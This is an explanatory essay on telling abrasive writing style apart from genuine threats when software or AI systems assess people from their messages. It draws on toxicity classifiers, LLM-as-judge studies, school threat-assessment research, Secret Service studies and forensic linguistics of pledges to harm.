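# Telling abrasive style from genuine threat when an AI assesses people from their writing

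## Rude writing, threatening writing and dangerous people

Threat assessment means judging whether a person who has caused concern is likely to attack someone, and deciding what to do about it. Psychologists, police officers and school staff do it using interviews, records and accounts from people who know the person. A case often begins with a piece of writing, such as an email or a post in a group chat. Software now screens far more of that writing than people could, and anyone can paste a message into a chatbot and ask whether its author is dangerous. It is easy to notice the manner of a text but hard to tell what its author intends. Abrasive style is any manner of writing that strikes a reader as rude or hostile, including swearing, insult and bluntness. It is common in the writing of harmless people, and someone preparing an attack may write calmly and spell everything correctly.

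Many of those who ask for such judgements are schools. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that thousands of American districts use programs such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Snapchat also scans messages and has alerted the FBI to what it found. Employers and worried friends can ask a chatbot for such a judgement, and some chatbot companies report their own users to the police. An alert can get the person under suspicion called to the principal's office, suspended (as described in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026)), arrested, or given a psychiatric examination against their will. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of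 some 1,200 alerts as non-issues, though officials there also credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

### Three questions about a message

A reader of a worrying message can ask whether it is rude, whether it states a threat, and whether its author is likely to hurt someone. Each question requires different evidence, but people confuse them, partly because in ordinary life the answers are often the same.

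Rudeness lies in readers' reactions, so researchers can measure it by asking readers, though they will not all agree. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had fifteen people rate each of 600 sentences for toxicity. Agreement was 0.68 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was higher, at 0.86, when raters judged how positive or negative a sentence was.

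A statement is threatening if it states or implies that someone will come to harm. A reader can usually tell from the language whether a sentence has that meaning, but whether the writer is serious is a separate question.

A person is dangerous, or poses a threat, if they have the intent and ability to do serious harm, whether or not they have said so. Threat-assessment researchers have long distinguished posing a threat from making one. In *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools*, Reddy, Borum and colleagues (2001), most of them at the US Secret Service, wanted assessors to ask whether a student currently poses a substantial risk to an identifiable person at school, rather than whether the student might behave aggressively at some point in adolescence.

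A text can supply evidence about whether its writer will turn to violence, but nobody is sure how much. Isabelle van der Vegt and two colleagues, writing for CREST, a British centre for security research, say that researchers do not yet know which features of wording separate violent writers who go on to act from those who do not. Their database held about 25 manifestos by lone-actor terrorists. Posts from extremist forums are far more plentiful, but researchers do not know what the people who wrote them did afterwards.

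### Four messages

Four invented messages pull the questions apart. All of them appear in the chat of one office, where Daniel is a colleague.

| Name | Message | Rude? | States a threat? | Evidence of danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fish message | "I will fucking kill whoever microwaved fish again. The whole floor stinks." | Yes | Yes, outright | None |
| The polite request | "Could whoever microwaved fish please not do it again? The smell reaches the whole floor. Thank you." | No | No | None |
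| The calm note | "Daniel leaves by the side door at ten past six each evening, alone. I have watched for three weeks and it does not vary. I have signed my will and found my dog a new home." | No | At most by implication | Yes |
| The angry note | "Three weeks I've watched that fucker Daniel. Side door, ten past six, on his own, every fucking night. I've signed my will and found the dog a new home." | Yes | At most by implication | Yes |

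The fish message is the only one that states a threat outright, and nobody in the office would take it literally. The calm note contains no hostile words, but it is alarming because its author has tracked one person's movements, knows when that person is alone, and has settled their own affairs as if they don't expect to be around much longer. The angry note contains the same information with swearing added. None of this proves intent. The calm note's author could be a lonely employee with a terminal illness who notices that person's movements from a desk by the window. Somebody should still find out soon. The fish message's author needs, at most, a reminder about appropriate language.

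An assessor who reacts to tone flags the fish message and the angry note, and passes the polite request and the calm note. That is two right out of four, the same as random guessing would get on average. Flagging the fish message is a false positive, the error of judging a harmless person dangerous. Passing the calm note is, if its author means harm, a false negative, the error of judging a dangerous person harmless. An assessor who looks only for explicit threats does worse. Only the fish message contains the word "kill", so this assessor flags the one person who is exaggerating and passes both people who have been watching Daniel.

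### Toxicity scores and thresholds

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a text a toxicity score, an estimate of how rude or offensive readers will find it. People label thousands of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its scores fit the labels. The rule that the labellers followed affects the program only through those labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The classifier picks up whatever examples with the same label have in common. If most of the texts marked as toxic contain swearing, swearing will raise the score a lot.

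The best-known classifier is Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and large publishers ran it on their comment sections. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, but a decade of research relies on its scores. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the sort that drives people out of a discussion, so the toxicity score measures rudeness. Perspective scores insult, profanity and threat separately, so its designers did distinguish rude language from threatening language, but none of the scores assesses the author.

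It would be hard to add one because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the classifier scores a text without information about the sender, the target or the conversation around it. The fish message therefore gets the same score among friends as in an email to a stranger. The classifier also ignores everything after the first 501 characters.

A score has no effect until someone decides what the system should do with it and sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Talk, a program for running comment sections, uses a threshold of 0.8 unless the publisher changes it, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a draft comment scores higher, Talk warns the commenter and lets them reword it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, it goes to a human moderator; otherwise, it appears on the page.

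Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless text. Suppose a classifier gives the angry note 0.95, the fish message 0.90, the calm note 0.06 and the polite request 0.03. These numbers are made up, but a measure of rudeness should produce roughly that order. A threshold of 0.8 misses the calm note, while a threshold of 0.05 catches it but still flags the fish message, along with a good deal of ordinary office chat. No threshold gets all four right, because the fish message scores higher than the calm note.

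Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured this kind of failure for hate speech, which differs from danger but poses the same difficulty. They ran an open toxicity classifier on two sorts of English sentence. Some were harmless but looked like hate, for instance because the writer swore with enthusiasm or quoted a hateful remark to object to it. The others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 52% of the harmless sentences and missed 42% of the hateful ones. Given one random sentence of each sort, it scored the hateful one higher 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The best of three guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text, did so 87% of the time. Individual human annotators scored 99% on a comparable measure, though the test's makers had kept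 only English sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended label.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the classifier's job. The user writes a prompt that explains in ordinary language what question to answer and what standard to apply, then adds the message. Researchers call this using a language model as a judge. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. It takes a written policy and a text, and returns a decision and its reasoning. A developer who dislikes the results can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. Unlike with a toxicity classifier, the developer can therefore ask the same model how rude a message is, whether it contains a threat, or whether it contains evidence that its author is preparing to hurt someone.

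These judges rate rudeness well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, using ten models. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings differed from the human ones by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify, another classifier. Both classifiers rated the sentences milder than people did. The judges' accuracy still depended on the set-up. Those that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and long prompts with examples cut the typical deviation from 0.21 to 0.12. Across the whole study, in which the judges also graded factual answers, the choice of model mattered most.

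A model that rates rudeness well may still fail to set it aside when judging danger. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives some reason to think so. The study gave models an explicit criterion, and they still erred in both directions. At least one flagged an ironic romantic line because of a single mild swear word. Models wrongly passed other texts, including a request, with no threatening wording, for things to say to encourage someone towards a harmful bodily condition.

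Running a reasoning model over every message on a platform is slow and expensive, so in some areas OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look and sends only that to the larger model. This is sensible, but if the classifiers respond to tone, a calmly worded threat never reaches the larger model, which might have recognized it.

### Why rare dangers produce false alarms

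Two of the four messages are alarming, a far larger share than in real life. The base rate is the share of people in the group under assessment who really are dangerous, and for planned, serious violence it is tiny. Reddy and colleagues cite American figures from the late 1990s, when a student had about a 1 in 8 chance of getting into a physical fight at school during the year and at most a 1 in 1 million chance of dying there by homicide or suicide.

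With a base rate that low, even a very good test mostly raises false alarms. In Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible*, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie gives the example of a test that is right 99% of the time and is given to 100,000 people, one of whom will become a shooter. The test wrongly flags about 1,000 of the others, so even if it also catches the shooter, roughly 999 in every 1,000 flags are mistakes. A test with a tenth of the error rate would still flag about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. A test that raises many false alarms can also miss real attackers. Reddy and colleagues warn that a profile of the typical attacker will mostly pick out students who would never attack anyone, and will miss attackers who do not fit it.

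The base rate is higher among people who have made a threat than in a whole school, which is why Ritchie thinks that responding to threats as they arise may be the best schools can do. The base rate also limits what a score can mean. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not. A toxicity score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that a comment from an ordinary discussion has a nine-in-ten chance of being toxic, let alone that its author has a nine-in-ten chance of being dangerous.

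### Matched pairs and contrast pairs

Testers can check whether an assessor judges by style or by evidence by comparing its verdicts on pairs of texts. A matched pair is two texts with the same content but different styles, which a fair assessor should judge alike. The calm note and the angry note are a matched pair. The polite request and the fish message are nearly one, except that the fish message adds the word "kill". A contrast pair is two texts in the same style, only one of which contains evidence of danger, so a good assessor should judge them differently. The fish message and the angry note are a contrast pair, and so are the polite request and the calm note.

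Either sort of pair can mislead when used alone. An assessor that flags everybody or nobody treats both members of every matched pair alike. An assessor that gives scores might rank every contrast pair correctly and still add a penalty for swearing, which only matched pairs would expose.

Contrast pairs are already in use for other harms. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) built a set of 2,332 synthetic messages about fraud, bullying and similar harms, in English, Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian, to test a commercial screening service called Tuteliq Detect. The set matches each harmful message with harmless ones, some of which differ from it only by a minimal edit. The service caught 95.1% of perpetrators' messages but only 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, such as a worried friend might send, although Tuzhykov submitted those reports without the settings the service offers for them.

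An assessor that has only the text cannot tell some contrast pairs apart. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for Tuteliq, imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" going to a 13-year-old, once from an unknown adult and once from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The two cases differ only in the sender and the rest of the conversation.

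## Making a threat and posing a threat

*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995), a short guide for American police, distinguishes making a threat from posing one: some people who make threats ultimately pose one, many do not, and some who pose a threat never make one. People make threats for many reasons, including to let off steam, and only some of those who do so intend to hurt someone or are able to.

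The guide opens with the case of John Salvi, who seems to have posed a threat without making one. In April 1993, a few weeks after an activist shot dead a doctor at a Florida abortion clinic, Salvi told the leader of a group protesting in Massachusetts that the killer was a hero. She found him disturbing enough to mention to a police officer. In the account that the guide quotes, he threatened nobody. In December 1994 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at two clinics in the same town, and prosecutors charged Salvi. The case was chosen after the shootings, and it doesn't show how many people say such things and never hurt anyone.

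Fein and colleagues want investigators to look for what they call attack-related behaviours, such as taking an interest in particular targets, following or approaching one, or obtaining a weapon. Investigators then try to work out whether the person is moving towards an attack or away from one, and they pay attention if the person has made a will or given away possessions. The calm note about Daniel would worry them a great deal. The guide's examples of reports that may mean trouble vary widely in tone. In one, a former spouse keeps telephoning, cursing and hanging up. In another, a man tells a judge in his fifth letter of the year that he loves her passionately.

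### What attackers had told people

The best-known evidence for the distinction between making a threat and posing one is a Secret Service study of the 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) reports that none of the 43 who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Among all 83, fewer than a tenth had made a direct threat to the target or to the police.

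Two-thirds of these people, though, had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, either to relatives, friends and colleagues or in a diary. Meloy (2011), in *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures*, reports that only 7% of people in the same study had directly threatened the target or the police, but 63% had at some point made a direct, indirect or conditional threat about the target. Most had therefore made threats, though rarely to the target or the police, so it is misleading to sum the study up, as people sometimes do, by saying that assassins don't make threats.

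The researchers started from attackers and looked back, so they could not learn how many people talk about attacking a politician and never try. They also could not study people who threatened a public figure but gave up after a prompt response. Fein and Vossekuil think there may have been many such people, and leaving them out makes direct threats look less informative than they are. Most of the 83 had a history of explosive, angry behaviour, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether that set them apart from other people with grievances.

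### Leakage before mass shootings

Threat assessors use the word leakage for telling a third party, on purpose or not, that one intends to attack someone. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out shootings that killed at least four people in a public place in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Using diaries, court files, news reports and similar records, the researchers found leakage in 79 cases, or 46%. It was much more common among those who attacked primary or secondary schools, where 12 of the 13 attackers had leaked their intent.

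Only 35 of these 79 people had mentioned a shooting, while the other 44 had spoken of violence in more general terms. Peterson and colleagues recorded 52 as having leaked in person and 10 online, although many of the cases predate social media. Software that scans messages cannot detect a spoken remark to a colleague or a girlfriend. The only text it receives may be a worried message from the person who heard the remark, a kind of report that Tuteliq Detect often missed in Tuzhykov's test.

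Leakage was associated with a history of counselling and with having been suicidal, but showed no clear link with a wish for fame. Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage is often a cry for help, and that punishing it may make things worse. The estimates are imprecise. The odds of leakage were 7 times as high for shooters with prior counselling, but the data are compatible with anything from 2 to about 25 times. Part of this link may also come from how the researchers handled missing information. They counted it as a "no", so shooters whose lives reporters had investigated thoroughly were more likely to have both counselling and leakage on record. For the same reason, the 46% figure for leakage is probably too low.

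### How a school team sorts threats

Schools often have to judge threats, and 85% of American schools report having a team to do this (Cornell, 2025, *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment*). Many schools used to follow zero-tolerance rules, which punished joking threats the same way as planned violence. In *BTAM*, a review of what happens after school threat assessments, Daviess (2026) mentions a 10-year-old whom police arrested over joking comments that someone had mistaken for serious threats.

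Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia began developing an alternative in 2001, now called the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines. Florida's public schools used it from 2019 to 2023, as Maeng (2024), in *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida*, recounts. It turns on whether a threat is transient, meaning that the student made it in anger or jest and has no lasting intent to hurt anyone, or substantive, meaning that it is serious enough to need protective action. In outline, a team works like this:

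1. Someone on the team interviews the student, the target and any witnesses, and writes down exactly what the student said or did. If none of it expressed an intention to hurt anyone, the team records that there was no threat.
2. The team tries to resolve the threat as transient. Was the student joking, using a figure of speech or venting anger that has since passed? Will they explain themselves, take it back or apologise?
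3. If the team cannot resolve it that way, it treats the threat as substantive. It warns the target, takes precautions and deals with the quarrel behind the threat. Plausible detail, repetition, a weapon or an attempt to recruit helpers all point towards a substantive threat.
4. The team grades a substantive threat by the harm involved. A threat to fight is serious, while a threat to kill, rape or use a lethal weapon is very serious.
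5. After a very serious threat, the team also arranges a mental health assessment and a police investigation, writes a safety plan and checks that people follow it.

The violence of the wording affects the grade only at the fourth step, after the team has decided whether the student meant the threat. Suppose a boy shouts "I'm going to kill you" at an opponent who has just fouled him. If he apologises that afternoon and the other boy laughs about it, the case ends at the second step. Now suppose another boy quietly says he will see his opponent by the bike sheds on Friday, and has asked two cousins to come along. The team should treat that threat as substantive, though its wording is milder. The team relies on interviews in both cases. A classifier cannot interview anyone, and a chatbot can question only the person who pasted in the message, who may not know the answers.

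*School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2023) covers 23,135 assessments from the 2021–22 school year. Teams found no threat in 17.8% of them, a transient threat in 64%, a serious one in 13.4% and a very serious one in 4.7%.

### What happened after the teams decided

*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 of them, or 10.9%. Students attacked after about a third of substantive threats and after fewer than a tenth of transient ones.

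"Attack" has a broad meaning here. Maeng and colleagues studied what look like largely the same records. In the 14,365 cases where schools had noted the outcome, students carried out the threat in 5.9% and tried and failed in another 6.4%. Neither figure alone is close to 10.9%, so Kerere and colleagues probably counted averted attempts as well as completed attacks. Most of the violence was also minor by the standards of the Secret Service study. Of the 843 attacks that Maeng and colleagues classed as carried out, 33 led to a broken bone or hospital stay.

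Kerere and colleagues report 38 serious injuries and give this as 0.4%, but 38 is 0.27% of their 14,126 cases and 2.5% of their 1,533 attacks. A rate of 0.4% would require a total of about 8,400 to 10,900 cases. Those may be the cases in which schools recorded whether anyone was hurt, but the abstract does not give the denominator. Whether the rate is 0.27% or 0.4%, serious injury followed fewer than 1 in 200 assessments.

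The gap between a third and a tenth suggests that the teams sort threats with some skill. The gap might have been wider if nobody had acted on the teams' decisions, because protective action presumably prevented some attacks after substantive threats. But the schools supplied both the classifications and the outcomes, and staff who had called a threat substantive may have been more inclined to record a later scuffle as an attack. Cornell, who developed the guidelines and co-wrote the study, also has a financial interest in training schools to use them, which the Florida reports disclose.

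Even a skilled team makes both kinds of error. About two-thirds of substantive threats led to no attack. Transient threats seldom led to one, but they are so common that they still account for a good share of the violence. If 64% of the cases that Kerere and colleagues studied were transient, and 7% of those led to an attack, then roughly two in every five attacks followed a threat that a team had judged not to be serious. Most of these attacks were presumably fights, but occasionally the result is much worse. Daviess describes a student in the Denver area who killed another student and himself in 2013. A team had rated him a low-level risk despite his significant history of threatening behaviour, without taking all the available information into account.

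Grading threats by the harm they mention adds little to predicting which ones will lead to an attempted attack. Daviess compares two large studies. In both, around 30% of very serious threats led to an attempt, compared with 21.5% of serious threats in one study and 32.6% in the other. Once a team had decided that both students meant their threats, one who threatened to kill someone was therefore not consistently more likely to attack than one who threatened to start a fight. The grade still matters, because a killing is much worse than a fight, and teams presumably watched the very serious cases more closely.

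The team's conclusion was much more strongly associated with an attack than any characteristic of the student. Compared with cases in which teams found no threat, the odds of an attack were about 12 times as high when they judged the threat serious and 13 times as high when they judged it very serious. The strongest student characteristic in the study, receiving free or reduced-price school meals, was associated with 1.8 times the odds. These figures cover only students who had been referred to a team. Black students were overrepresented in that group, making up 21% of enrolment in the Florida districts but 37% of the students referred. The records don't show how much of that difference reflects students' behaviour and how much reflects adults' reactions to it.

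Peterson and colleagues object that sorting threats into transient and substantive may be too narrow, because so many mass shooters leaked only a vague intention to be violent. This seems a fair warning about what people report, since a friend may not think a vague remark worth mentioning. It is less convincing as a criticism of what a team does with a report, because an interview can lead the team to reclassify a vague remark as a substantive threat. Their data also leave out everyone who made vague remarks and did nothing, so a school cannot use them to estimate how many such remarks it would have to follow up for each attack it prevented.

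### The eight warning behaviours

For planned attacks more generally, many assessors look for eight warning behaviours, patterns of conduct that the psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed in 2012 as signs of rising risk. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, tested them on 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. After the threat, 133 had committed or attempted physical violence and 124 had not. The table defines each behaviour and gives the percentage of each group that reported it, calculated from the paper's counts.

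| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Violent later | Not violent later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, that tests one's ability to be violent | 62% | 15% |
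| Energy burst | A rise in the frequency or variety of activities related to the target | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of one's intent to be violent | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Telling the target that one will hurt them | 83% | 73% |

Seven of the eight behaviours clearly separate the two groups, but direct threats barely do. This is partly because everyone in the study had threatened someone in some way, which left little room for the groups to differ on direct threats. But an assessor who has received a threatening message is in the same situation, since they already know about the threat and need to find out what else the person has been doing.

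The behaviours tend to occur together, so Almond and colleagues checked which ones still helped to predict violence after allowing for the others. Planning, a burst of activity and new aggression did. Each was associated with roughly three to four times the odds of violence (the number of people who were violent divided by the number who were not). The uncertainty ranges are wide, from 1.9 to 8.3 for planning and from 1.3 to 6.4 for new aggression. People who were not violent also reported some of the behaviours, averaging 2.1 of the eight, compared with 5.3 in the violent group.

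There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Almond and colleagues recruited their participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and relied entirely on what they said about themselves. The researchers excluded 88 of the 345 people who took the survey because they answered the same question differently at the beginning and end. Among those who remained, 24 reported an attempted or completed homicide. That is hard to believe of a group of online workers who were mostly married and university-educated, and it suggests that some careless or untruthful answers got through. Someone who ticks "yes" to everything would appear both violent and full of warning signs, which would exaggerate the link between the two. Participants may also have remembered planning more readily if they had gone on to hurt someone. In addition, the study counted everything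 from shoving and spitting to murder as violence.

Studies of more serious offenders found similar patterns in several of the behaviours. Almond and colleagues cite comparisons in which school shooters and terrorists showed more planning than people who had caused concern but never attacked. The terrorists had also made direct threats less often, possibly because a threat warns the victim.

Only leakage and direct threats are kinds of communication. The other six are things a person does, thinks or feels, so a reader learns of them from a message only if the author mentions them. The calm note about Daniel describes something very like planning. The fish message, read literally, contains a direct threat and none of the other seven.

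### Threats still count

Meloy reviewed six studies of people who had sent odd or disturbing communications to politicians and celebrities. Together, the studies indicated that writers were more likely to turn up in person if their communications contained no threat, and also if they contained nothing hostile, abusive or degrading. Even so, Meloy lists five studies in which between 21% and 41% of people who had directly threatened a public figure later approached that figure. Some assessors had taken the lower risk to mean that a person who makes a direct threat does not pose one. Meloy calls this a logical error because it treats a lower risk as no risk.

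*Threats to public figures and association with approach* (James, Farnham and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the list's figures differently. It gives 23% as the share of letter-writers in one study who had made a threat, and 21% as the share of approachers in another who had done so. Neither is the share of threateners who approached. The paper's summary of the second study, which covered 4,387 files on problem contacts with the US Congress, gives enough detail to calculate that share. About 15% of the cases with a threat involved an approach, compared with about 26% of the cases without one. Researchers in two of the other studies deliberately chose equal numbers of approachers and non-approachers, so no percentage from those studies describes ordinary mail. Meloy's argument does not depend on the exact figures, however, because 15% is still far too many to ignore.

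James and colleagues suspected that the earlier results conflicted because the studies had mixed people with different motives. They followed 126 cases at a company that assesses threats to public figures and large businesses, gathering information as each case developed. They included only people who had written or called before any approach, and counted threats of all kinds, including threats to sue or to damage someone's reputation. Of the 98 people who had made a threat, 30 (31%) later approached the target, as did 10 (36%) of the 28 who had not. These rates are too close to tell apart in a group of this size.

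The results changed when the 51 people with a grievance were considered separately from the 42 who wanted a relationship. Among the aggrieved, 9 of the 20 who had threatened physical violence made an approach, compared with 5 of the other 31. Among those seeking a relationship, people who had threatened violence were less likely to approach, but the difference could have been due to chance. Abusive language followed a similar pattern, with 11 of the 24 aggrieved people who had used it in their threats making an approach, compared with 3 of the other 27. This counts against the view that an assessor should always disregard tone, because abuse went with a higher risk of approach in this group.

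The writer's purpose mattered as well. James and colleagues sorted threats by their apparent purpose. One category, "shocking", covers threats made simply to cause distress, and only 2 of the 27 people in it went on to approach. Whether a threat could practically be carried out made no detectable difference.

These numbers are small, and James and colleagues ran many comparisons without correcting for results that would look significant by chance. They advise caution about results no stronger than the one they found for violent threats; the result for abusive language is somewhat firmer. Approaches are also a poor proxy for attacks, because the study's definition covers both someone who turns up at an office to complain and someone who arrives with a knife.

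Fein and colleagues' three statements still hold. Most of the people who made threats in the 2022 study never came near the target, and a quarter of those who did approach had made no threat. The stronger claim that a threat is uninformative, or even reassuring, does not hold. A threat is a good reason to ask questions, most importantly about what the person wants and what they have already done. A message without a threat is reason to ask the same questions if it describes watching, planning or preparing to die.

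## What the wording of a threat says about intent

A content moderator, or a chatbot judging a pasted message, usually has only the words, while an investigator can also ask the threatener's relatives and colleagues what that person has been doing. Linguists have compared threats that people carried out with threats that they didn't, to test whether words alone reveal intent.

### Direct threats and pledges to harm

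In a direct threat, the writer tells the victim, "I will hurt you." In much of what alarms schools and platforms, the writer instead tells somebody else, or the whole internet, "I will hurt them." Hurt and Grant (2018), in *Pledging to harm*, call this a pledge to harm. It overlaps with leakage, but a pledge is meant for a reader, whereas people can leak their plans by accident.

The audience may affect the wording. People who threaten a victim directly expect resistance, while those who write to a third party may hope for sympathy and so have reason to explain themselves. Hurt and Grant therefore doubt that findings about direct threats apply to pledges. The fish message is grammatically a pledge because it refers to "whoever microwaved fish", but the culprit is probably reading it. The two notes about Daniel are neither threats nor pledges in this sense, because their writers never say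 what they will do.

### Fourteen pledges

The forensic linguists Hurt and Grant collected 14 pledges written in American English. In six cases, the writer took some step to carry out the pledge. One of these was Dylann Roof's blog post, written before he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. In the other eight, the writer took no known step. These included an anonymous email that led Los Angeles to close 900 schools, and a Facebook post threatening to shoot police officers. Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014, appears in both groups because Hurt and Grant used two passages from his manifesto, one about an attack he attempted and another about one he did not.

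They marked every expression in which a writer judged people, and sorted these judgements under five headings: how unusual, capable, dependable, truthful and ethical the people were. Most words for violence fell under capability, because killing or injuring someone takes away their ability to act. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Not carried out (8 texts) | Carried out (6 texts) |
|---|---|---|
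| Total length in words | 1,552 | 2,638 |
| Words for violent acts or their results, per 1,000 | 26 | 6 |
| All judgements of capability, per 1,000 | 36 | 13 |
| Judgements of right and wrong, per 1,000 | 15 | 29 |
| Share of those moral judgements that condemn | 93% | 70% |

The pledges that their writers did not carry out were far more violent in wording and at least six times as likely to place the violence in the future. Four of the six people who attacked used guns, yet the verbs "shoot" and "open fire" appear only in the pledges of those who did not attack. The attackers wrote more about right and wrong, praised people as well as condemning them, and often blamed society in general. Hurt and Grant conclude that an assessor should not take a more menacing text as a sign that its author intends to act on it.

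The doctoral thesis *Pledging to Harm* (Hurt, 2020) suggests that one of the two groups of writers was announcing violence and the other was explaining it. This is plausible, because someone who sends a bomb hoax wants to frighten people, and violent words are good for that, while someone about to kill may want to be understood. It also fits the finding by James and colleagues that people who threatened a public figure simply to cause distress seldom turned up in person.

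### How much fourteen texts can show

The sample is tiny. At the reported rates, the contrast in violent language is based on about 40 words in one group and 16 in the other. Two texts, Rodger's unattempted plan and Gilberto Valle's chat messages about abducting and cooking women, contain roughly half or more of the first group's violent verbs. Without them, the rate of such verbs falls from 22 to 12 per 1,000, which is still more than twice the rate in the pledges that people carried out. The second group is also lopsided, because 37% of its words come from a single essay by Alex Hribal, a 16-year-old who stabbed or slashed 21 people at his school, and that essay is full of moral judgements.

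Hurt and Grant used a chi-square test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The test treats each counted word as independent evidence, but a writer who uses a word once is likely to use it again. Rodger's unattempted plan, for example, contains "suffer" or "suffering" four times in 230 words. Because the words came from only 13 writers, the test makes the results look more certain than they are. A fairer test would give each of the 14 texts one score and compare those scores.

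The way Hurt found the texts may be a bigger problem. The searches usually began with a news report. A threat that nobody carries out tends to make the news when its wording frightens people, and Hurt included such texts only if their tone had worried the authorities. An attacker's writing makes the news because of the attack, however mild the writing is. This difference could make the unfulfilled pledges look more violent even if violent wording had nothing to do with intent.

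The absence of an attack does not prove that the writer never intended one. Police may have intervened first, or the writer may have lacked a weapon. Hurt accepts this and looked for signs of preparation. When a student threatened a school in Washington state, for example, police found no guns and did not believe there was an active plan. Rodger's case is harder because "not carried out" describes a passage, not its writer. He killed six people but never attempted one plan he wrote about, and by Hurt's later count that plan is the most typical text in the "not carried out" group. An assessor who took its violence as reassurance would have dismissed him.

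All 14 texts are in informal Standard American English. The only two writers known to be women, both African American, are in the group that did not act. The sample is too small to separate the effects of intent from those of gender or background, and it is no guide to threats written in African American English.

### The same texts again, and a blind test

Hurt's later publications are not separate confirmation. The thesis analyses the same 14 pledges. *Perseus's Shield* (Hurt, 2025) again examines 14 authentic threats, finds more hostility among the writers who did not act, and explains this with an idea from the thesis. These are almost certainly the same texts. *'Might kill at least fifteen tomorrow'* (Hurt, 2026), a study of verbs such as "will" and "must", probably uses them too, since its title quotes the Facebook post about shooting police officers.

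The thesis adds new measurements. Half of the pledges that people carried out contain some version of "I have no choice", compared with none of the pledges they did not carry out. Only people who went on to act described the attack as something they must do. This resembles "last resort", one of the eight warning behaviours, but it comes from three or four writers. Hurt also counted words that intensify a statement, such as "extremely", and found no reliable difference between the groups, so in these texts, at least, the writers who meant it did not express themselves more forcefully.

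Hurt then tried the method on six more pledges, supplied by a retired police officer, while Hurt's supervisor withheld the outcomes. Hurt read the texts closely and also used 147 language features to score which of the original groups each one resembled more. Both approaches gave the same answers and got four of the six right, one fewer than if Hurt had guessed that none of the writers would act. They missed the only writer who had acted. That writer had threatened three murders and a bombing, using "I will" throughout, and later assaulted one of the people named. Hurt took the wording for the style of someone who wants to frighten people.

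When Hurt kept only the features that had differed significantly in the original texts, the score rose to five out of six, but only because the method labelled every text harmless. Hurt also reports an accuracy of 19 out of 21, but that total includes the 14 texts from which the features came. Both misclassified texts were by people who acted.

Hurt describes a study in which the linguist Tammy Gales examined 470 threatening letters and found that predictions with verbs such as "will" were more common in threats that nobody carried out. In a separate study by Sharon Smith, polite writers were more likely to act, and whether a threat was direct, conditional or vague made no difference. Other researchers disagree about conditional threats, such as "if you leave me, I'll kill you". Guidance on partner violence treats them as a sign of danger, but people who sent them to American politicians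 were less likely to approach those politicians. The same wording may therefore indicate more danger or less, depending on who is threatening whom.

### Hunters, howlers and talkers

Threat assessors distinguished making threats from acting on them long before linguists began counting words. In *Hunters and Howlers*, a history of threats and violence against American federal judges and court officials, Calhoun (1998) gave them two popular terms for this distinction. Hunters intend to hurt someone and take steps towards doing so, while howlers make threats to get attention or cause alarm.

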